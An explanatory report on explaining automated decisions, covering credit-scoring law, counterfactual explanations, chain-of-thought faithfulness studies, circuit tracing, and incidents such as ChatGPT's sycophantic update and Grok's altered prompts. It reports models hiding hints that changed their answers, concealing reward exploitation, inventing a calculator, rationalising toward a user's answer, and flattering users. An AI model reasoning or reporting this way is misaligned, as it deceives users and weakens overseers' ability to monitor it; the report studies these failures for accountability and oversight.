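Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited who can claim an explanation. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A lower court sided with him because such companies treat the score as decisive. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not identified any specific decision that the score had led to (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The possibility that the score had harmed him was not enough. This is awkward for customers, because often only the retailer knows what it did with the score.

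In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth presumes that if a business pays a credit agency for scores, the score decisively influenced the business's decision, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This makes things easier for customers and seems fairer, since the companies have the evidence.

### One invented score, explained in three ways

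Suppose a scoring company gives points for three factors and adds them up. The phone company accepts anyone with at least 150 points. The applicant is 31, moved house eight months ago and has one unpaid debt on record.

| Factor | Points available | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Age (A) | Under 25: 30; 25 to 39: 60; 40 or over: 90 | 60 |
| Time at current address (T) | Under 2 years: 20; 2 to 5 years: 50; over 5 years: 80 | 20 |
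| Unpaid debts on record (D) | None: 90; one: 30; two or more: 0 | 30 |

Her score is 60 + 20 + 30 = 110, so the phone company refuses her. The company could truthfully say that it weighted the three factors equally, because the formula adds them together. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK that answer, and the applicant here would learn nothing from it about why she was refused.

The company could explain the refusal in three better ways. One is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the data that would have reversed the result.

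| Form | What the company tells her | What she can check | What she cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Score = A + T + D, with a minimum of 150 | The sum, if she also gets the points table | Almost anything, if she gets only the formula |
| Plain explanation | "We used your age, your time at your address and your recorded debts. Your recent move and your unpaid debt cost you the most points." | Whether the data are right, and whether it was fair to use them | The sum, or how close she came to passing |
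| Counterfactual | "With no unpaid debt on record, you would have scored 170 and passed." | Whether disputing the debt is worth her time | Which other data counted against her |

If the debt belongs to someone with the same name, the counterfactual is the most useful of the three, because she learns from it that correcting this one error would have changed the decision. But several counterfactuals are true. She would also have scored 170 if she had lived at her address for more than five years, while being over 40 would have brought her only to 140, which is still a refusal. The company can choose which counterfactual to give her, and if it gives the one about the debt, she won't learn that moving house counted against her. The CJEU said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, so a counterfactual this short would probably not be enough without the plain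 explanation.

All three forms of explanation depend on the company's honesty. If it had marked CK down for her postcode and then blamed the debt, each explanation could still look reasonable. She had a clue only because the company's account of her good rating contradicted the refusal. A false account that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to catch. The expert's comparison with other people's scores would help to detect one.

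### Counterfactuals from complex models

Having fewer debts or staying longer at the same address never lowers the invented score. A model learned from data may not behave this way, and then a true counterfactual can be bad advice.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, illustrate this with a loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and says that she should increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan rests on two assumptions:

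- **Monotonicity:** having more than $14,000 will not turn the approval back into a refusal.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** $14,000 will still be enough when other things about her have changed, such as her age.

She might also assume that the bank would give similar applicants similar advice, which the researchers call stability around the input.

This depends on the decision boundary, which separates the combinations of data that lead to approval from those that lead to refusal. If the boundary is smooth, her assumptions are probably safe. But some common models have very irregular boundaries. A random forest, for example, combines the results of many small decision trees, and its boundary can leave pockets of approval surrounded by refusals. If the bank's counterfactual lies in one of these pockets, it is true that she would have got the loan with $14,000, but she might be refused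 with $15,000, or with $14,000 at the age of 34.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is "non-informative", meaning roughly that it gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. They cite a 2021 paper by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can deliberately train a model to have unstable counterfactuals. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether the model that scored her is one of these.

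An irregular decision boundary is a bigger problem for someone planning a new application than for someone contesting an old decision. If the bank's records wrongly gave an applicant's balance as $4,000 when it was really $14,000, the counterfactual shows that the mistake caused the refusal, however irregular the boundary is elsewhere. Counterfactuals therefore remain useful for contesting decisions, which is the main purpose of the GDPR right. Companies should be more careful about presenting them as advice.

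Explanations that give each factor a share of the result have a similar weakness. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, divides the gap between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the factors. This works well for the invented score, because the points for age don't depend on the other two factors. In more complex models the factors interact. Günther and colleagues give a heart disease example in which the SHAP values for age rise with age across a group of similar patients, which suggests that the model treats older patients as higher risk. But when the researchers changed one patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell as age rose.

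Their remedy is an "explanation card", which the system's provider attaches to each explanation to state when it holds. In one example, which uses a model trained on old German credit data, the card advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. A card can also show that the advice holds only within a range too narrow to be useful. The idea is sensible because it gives the work to the provider, which can examine the model. But the researchers have not yet tested whether the cards help people avoid mistakes, and a card is of little use once the bank replaces the model.

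A lender can also avoid much of the trouble of explaining a score by using a simpler model. According to research cited in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), banks often do this already because simple models are accurate enough and their staff find them easier to work with.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks a technical explanation is the wrong thing to give a consumer, because weights and formulas help engineers find bugs but don't help a rejected customer act. In his view, a lender owes the customer a justification, which is an argument showing how the decision follows from the facts of the case and the relevant laws and contract terms. He compares lenders to judges, who have to give reasons that others can examine but don't have to describe their neurons firing or their minds wandering during the hearing. A bank that buys a score should not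 be able to justify a decision just by citing the score, just as a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case.

This is persuasive about what formulas leave out. In the invented case, the applicant can follow the arithmetic and still wonder why a recent move should count against her for a €10 contract. A formula can't explain why the move is relevant, and that question may be her best ground for objecting. EU guidelines on automated decisions, which both Górski and the CJEU cite, already go some way towards justification, because under them companies should say why they consider the data relevant as well as which data they used.

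A good justification for a decision may not be the real reason for it. A lender could justify a refusal by pointing to an unpaid debt when the model had relied on a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin. Górski himself warns that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a score. The reasons language models give for their own answers can also differ from the real ones. This gap is tolerable in human judges partly because a higher court can reconsider the case from the beginning. A company that scores millions of people applies the same hidden rule to all of them, so the rule matters more than any argument about one customer.

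CK's case supports asking for an explanation before a justification. The company's account did not fit what had happened to her, and a more eloquent account would only have made the mismatch harder to see. The words "actually applied" in the ruling address this problem. Once a customer knows what determined her score, she can demand a justification for it, and the company can no longer defend a more convenient reason instead.

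### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation from the deployer, which in a case like CK's would be the phone company rather than the scoring company. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the right could also help someone whose application an employee rejected after looking at a score.

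In other respects Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR right. It applies only to AI systems, and a points table that people wrote by hand, like the invented one above, would probably not count as one. It also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to an explanation of the logic and risks of automated credit assessments. Günther and colleagues think a loan applicant could rely on Article 86 in some circumstances. A phone contract is a harder case, because a monthly phone bill is not obviously consumer credit. But where the decision is fully automated, as in CK's case, the GDPR already gives the customer a right to an explanation, so Article 86 would probably add little.

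The start date of Article 86 is unclear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Probably, then, nobody can use the right in practice until 2 December 2027, and a customer in CK's position has to rely on the GDPR until then.

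## Language models: does the stated reasoning show the real cause of an answer?

A credit agency that scores customers with a points table can look up why someone's score was low, even if it then tells the customer something else, but the maker of a language model has no such table. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of the answer, though it may not show the real cause. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

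Whether they are right depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what in fact caused the output.

### Why the text can differ from the computation

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It runs its whole network once to choose a token, adds the token to the text, and runs the network again. Writing out reasoning helps because each run can use what earlier runs wrote. In a long multiplication, for example, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

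The text doesn't show any of the extensive computation inside each run of the model. The model may in effect settle on an answer at the start and then produce reasoning that leads up to it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call this post-hoc rationalisation. They also describe cases where the model needs the extra runs it gets by writing out its reasoning, but the words don't describe what those runs compute. In both cases, the stated reasoning can be fluent and relevant but wrong about what caused the answer.

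The usual training does little to prevent this. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, such as giving the correct answer to a maths problem. If the reward depends only on the answer, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach the correct answer, whether or not it accurately describes how the model got there.

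A chain of thought may be informative even when it is inaccurate. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accepts that not everything in a chain of thought should be taken at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning. Similarly, a teacher can learn how a student reached an answer from rough work that leaves out a lot.

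### The hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know the real causes of a model's answer, so they can't check its stated reasons against them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got around this by introducing a cause themselves. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and compared a model's answers with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the reasoning should have mentioned it.

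The stated reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later adapted the experiment for other models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Two of the six types of hint were an expert's opinion and an answer the model had supposedly given before. Three others revealed the answer in data attached to the question, in the code of a grading program, or as information obtained without permission. The sixth was a visual pattern.

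The measure is a simple fraction:

Faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it ÷ all answers changed by the hint

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the hint changes 40 of its answers. The hint appears in the stated reasoning for 10 of those 40, so the rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint did not visibly affect them. A rate of 25% means that when this sort of cause changed an answer, the stated reasoning omitted it three times in four. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's reasoning is false.

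Some answers that change when a hint is added would have changed without it, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without any hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint to the right answer, a careless experimenter would have attributed all 16 changes to the hint and marked the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

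According to METR, Anthropic's follow-up research corrects for this by assuming that a guess is equally likely to land on any option. Suppose each question in the example above has four options: the model's first answer, the hinted answer and two others, and that the model switched to one of the two others in 8 of the 100 questions. That is about 4 switches per option, so about 4 of the 40 switches to the hinted answer were probably also due to chance. Removing them gives 10 ÷ 36, or 28%.

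The correction is too small if the model can rule out some options. A model choosing between two plausible answers will often switch between them by chance, but will rarely switch to an option it has ruled out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more generally to judging faithfulness from single runs, since both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs.

The rate also depends on the hint. In Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR repeated with matching results, it was 60% for a hint that quoted an expert and 0% for one that revealed the grading code. METR then found that the rates were sensitive to small changes in how it presented the hints. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the basic finding that models often leave out a cause that changed their answer.

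Planted hints are also artificial, but unfaithful reasoning seems to occur without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions with no hints added. For instance, a model might argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. Models trained to reason did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

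### Whether newer models are more faithful

Young tested 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it varied widely by type of hint:

| Type of hint | What the prompt contained | Rate at which the reasoning mentioned it |
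|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Data tags containing an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that an automated grader supposedly expected | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly taken from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

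Most of the apparent improvement on 25% and 39% may come from the method. Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, where Chen and colleagues had got 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the language model that judged the answers counted more things as an acknowledgement. Judging the same answers with a keyword search and a panel of three language models gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young did not have people label a sample by hand, which would have helped to show which method was more accurate.

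Comparisons within Young's study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the older QwQ-32B, under every method Young used to judge the answers. Model size explained almost none of the variation in scores.

The evidence on the leading commercial models of late 2026 is mixed. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three companies had disclosed by mid-October. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, but less of it in more powerful models. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind did not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. No company published results from a full set of faithfulness tests, and those that published any results measured faithfulness differently, so nobody can yet say whether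 commercial models' reasoning is becoming more or less faithful overall.

Training probably accounts for much of the variation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up. Chen and colleagues had found that similar training raised faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. The results may differ because the studies used different models or measures. But Chen and colleagues also found that when models learned to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time, as one would expect if only the answer is rewarded. Developers can also train for faithfulness directly. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasons. Davies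 and Bearman want companies to test models before and after the later stages of training, which would show when a particular method reduces faithfulness.

### When a task needs written reasoning

The standard hints are so easy to use that a model can take in "a professor thinks the answer is A" in a single run of the network, without needing to write about it. METR therefore made the hints harder. The researchers collected 199 maths problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and for each model kept only the problems it had failed in all ten attempts. They then added 131 clues, some of which were small puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin plus 4,002.

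In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing something down. The researchers found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and they suspected that the model might have simply solved the problem in those three.

This result relies on a looser definition of faithfulness. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it contained every major step in working out the clue, even if it never mentioned that there was a clue. When METR required a mention, as Anthropic had, the models' reasoning was often unfaithful on hard clues too. The looser definition is reasonable for catching misconduct, because someone who sees a model counting letters during an algebra problem will know that something is wrong. Another language model, which saw only the problem, reasoning and answer, detected 99.3% of the cases where a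 clue had been used, but wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that hadn't used one.

Those error rates are fine for examining a run already under suspicion, but screening large numbers of runs is harder. If 10 runs out of 10,000 involved misconduct, such a detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 380 runs without misconduct, which somebody would have to check.

The models in METR's study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The researchers also had to tell them firmly to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR expects written reasoning to be much less informative about simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, which is what a rejected applicant would most want to know about.

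The range of tasks that need written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI describes the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning as "greatly expanded". METR's finding could therefore apply to less and less of what models do, even if it holds for every task that still needs written reasoning.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

Interpretability offers a way to check the stated reasoning against the computation itself. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Because single neurons are so hard to interpret, the method replaces them with units that are easier to label. It has five steps:

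1. **Build a substitute.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using "features", units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.
2. **Run one prompt.** They record which features are active and add an error term for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
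3. **Link the features.** The weight of a link is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. The links form an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt to the output.
4. **Simplify the graph.** A program removes the parts that contribute little, and the researchers group and label the rest by hand.
5. **Test it.** They alter features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

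The last step is essential. The graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same output as the model by a different route.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, the graph showed separate paths running in parallel. One path added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get an estimate near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

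When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features, so the model had not changed its method for the longer prompt.

Altering the features supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now the one that 9 plus 9 would give. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the same pattern would have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

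*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also suggests that models don't add as people do. It finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add by manipulating the helix.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model probably learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Nothing in its training made the explanation match the method, so it would be a mistake to call the explanation a lie.

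The model produced that explanation after its answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also traced some chains of thought. In one case the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

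In a third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This is probably the best demonstration so far that researchers can use tracing to tell real reasoning from invented reasoning, although they already had a good idea of what they would find.

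### What tracing misses

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

The substitute is also a rough copy. For a small test model with 18 layers, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test set that left out the easiest predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error in reproducing the neurons' output averaged 21.7%. The error terms correct this error on any single prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

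The method also leaves out attention, the part of the network that moves information between places in the text. A graph shows what information moved, but not why the model moved it. In the cosine example, Lindsey and colleagues could see that the model used the suggested answer but couldn't explain why it used it, which might be the most important question for an investigator.

Understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words also took a few hours of human effort in 2025, according to Anthropic. A chain of thought can be thousands of words long.

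### A false account can still predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure something more practical, which is whether a model's explanation helps people or programs to predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models tasks such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

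Score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The models tested scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information that other models lack. Larger models tended to score higher in both open-weight families, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

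Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the number of deaths was the same either way. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

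The approach is sensible for most users, who mainly need to know what a system will do. But a good score doesn't show that the explanation describes the real cause. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is false, yet it would predict Claude's answers to other sums very well as long as Claude kept getting them right. If Claude began to make mistakes, an engineer who believed the account would look for the fault in a step that didn't exist.

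### Using reasoning and tracing after an incident

Suppose the financial assistant that steered clients toward a fraudulent product had written out its reasoning before each recommendation. If the saved reasoning mentions a suspicious document, the investigators have a good lead, but they can't rule out a document just because it isn't mentioned, since models often leave out what influenced them.

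Either way, they can run the hint experiment in reverse by putting the same request to the same version of the model many times, with and without the document. If the assistant recommended the product in 80 of 100 runs with the document and in 20 of 100 without it, the document clearly affected the recommendation, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. They need many runs to account for the chance changes that METR measured. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and it would probably settle more questions than reading the stated reasoning, however closely.

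Investigators should also ask for the reasoning itself, because the final answer shows much less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Companies have some good reasons to keep the raw text private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR on agreed terms.

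Asking the model afterwards why it acted as it did is the weakest option, because the model generates a new explanation instead of providing a record of what happened. That explanation may be as plausible and as wrong as a model's claim that it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

Circuit tracing could help answer a narrow question about a short prompt, such as whether the product's name alone was enough to trigger the recommendation, and through which features. It would not reconstruct weeks of conversations. It also requires the model's weights, so only the provider of a closed model, or someone the provider gives access to, can do it. Outsiders can trace open-weight models with the software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). But *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes a public library for circuit tracing, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion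 parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

Investigators can trace how a model produced an answer months later if the provider has kept that version of the model and somebody has saved the full prompt, including any documents the model retrieved. With the same materials, they can also repeat the request with a suspected cause removed. If they have only the stated reasoning, they cannot test whether it shows the real cause of the answer.

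## ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's altered instructions: explaining a fault after release

When a chatbot starts behaving differently for millions of people within a day or two, the developer can look for what it changed, which is usually easier than explaining why a model gave one particular answer. OpenAI had to do this for ChatGPT in April 2025, as did Elon Musk's xAI for Grok in May and again in July, and both companies published a cause.

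### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model seeks human approval, often by appearing better to the people who judge it instead of giving better answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

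By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem of an outage.

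That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains its updates. During reinforcement learning, it scores each response on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Invented numbers show how such a signal can change what training favours:

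| Response | Quality | User rating | Score if ratings count for 10% | Score if ratings count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Flattering | 7 | 9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Training strengthens the honest response when ratings are weighted at 10% and the flattering one when they are weighted at 30%, even though the responses are the same. OpenAI believes its update had a similar effect by weakening the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the actual weightings. It also suspects that other parts of the update contributed, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

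The combined update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial relied on evidence such as thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them was likely to pass.

The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance, and it admitted that it had said too little about the changes in the release notes.

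### Grok's system prompt and the unauthorised change in May

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The model processes it with every request, so the developer can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone in minutes, without any training, by editing a few lines of text.

xAI had left Grok's system prompt open for users to read. In February 2025 some of them found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI, and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He took this as proof that the system was working.

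On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt for the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process.

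xAI did not name the person responsible, quote the added instruction or say when it removed it, so its statement does not establish how long the change lasted. Even the start time is uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time. The company promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

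### The faulty update in July

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic comments on X, expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Journalists could now read the published prompt, and they found a likely cause in it. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

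Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company had updated code that ran upstream of the bot. The update added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, just over 16 hours later. According to xAI, the model itself was not at fault, and people could still use Grok in private chats.

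To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what difference each part makes. They blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

Together, these instructions led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted the whole set and then tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behaviour, according to its full statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*.

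This explanation fits a bot that matched the tone of hateful users. It fits less well with the unprovoked hateful posts that a historian pointed to in KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for "horrific behavior"*. The instruction about giving offence might account for those posts, and the line in the published prompt might also have contributed. xAI removed that line on the same day that it switched off the bot, so the timing of the repair doesn't separate the two causes. The timing of the outburst somewhat favours xAI's version, because the public line was already in place from the weekend, before the outburst began.

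### Repairing a prompt and repairing a model

xAI could trace the July fault to three instructions because a prompt is text. An engineer can delete a sentence, put the same posts through the model again and compare the replies. A reward signal affects billions of weights a little at a time, along with every other signal, and nobody can find the flattery in the weights and delete it. OpenAI had to put back the whole earlier model, which also meant giving up whatever the update had improved.

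A fault in the weights can also spread into later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious example. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Months later, staff noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

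The researchers then compared pairs of answers to the same tasks, with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score the goblin answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. OpenAI also reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. It dropped the Nerdy personality and the reward in 2026, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

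A prompt can therefore suppress a fault that remains in the weights, as OpenAI's Sunday-night change to ChatGPT also did. xAI did something similar in late 2025, when Grok was declaring Musk superior to famous athletes and painters. According to AllMind, xAI wrote in Grok's public prompt that the model tended to mirror its creators' public remarks, that this was not the desired policy, and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Anyone could therefore read about the defect before xAI had repaired it.

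Finding a fault in a prompt isn't always quick, though. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
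| A system prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from the tool's system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to that prompt.

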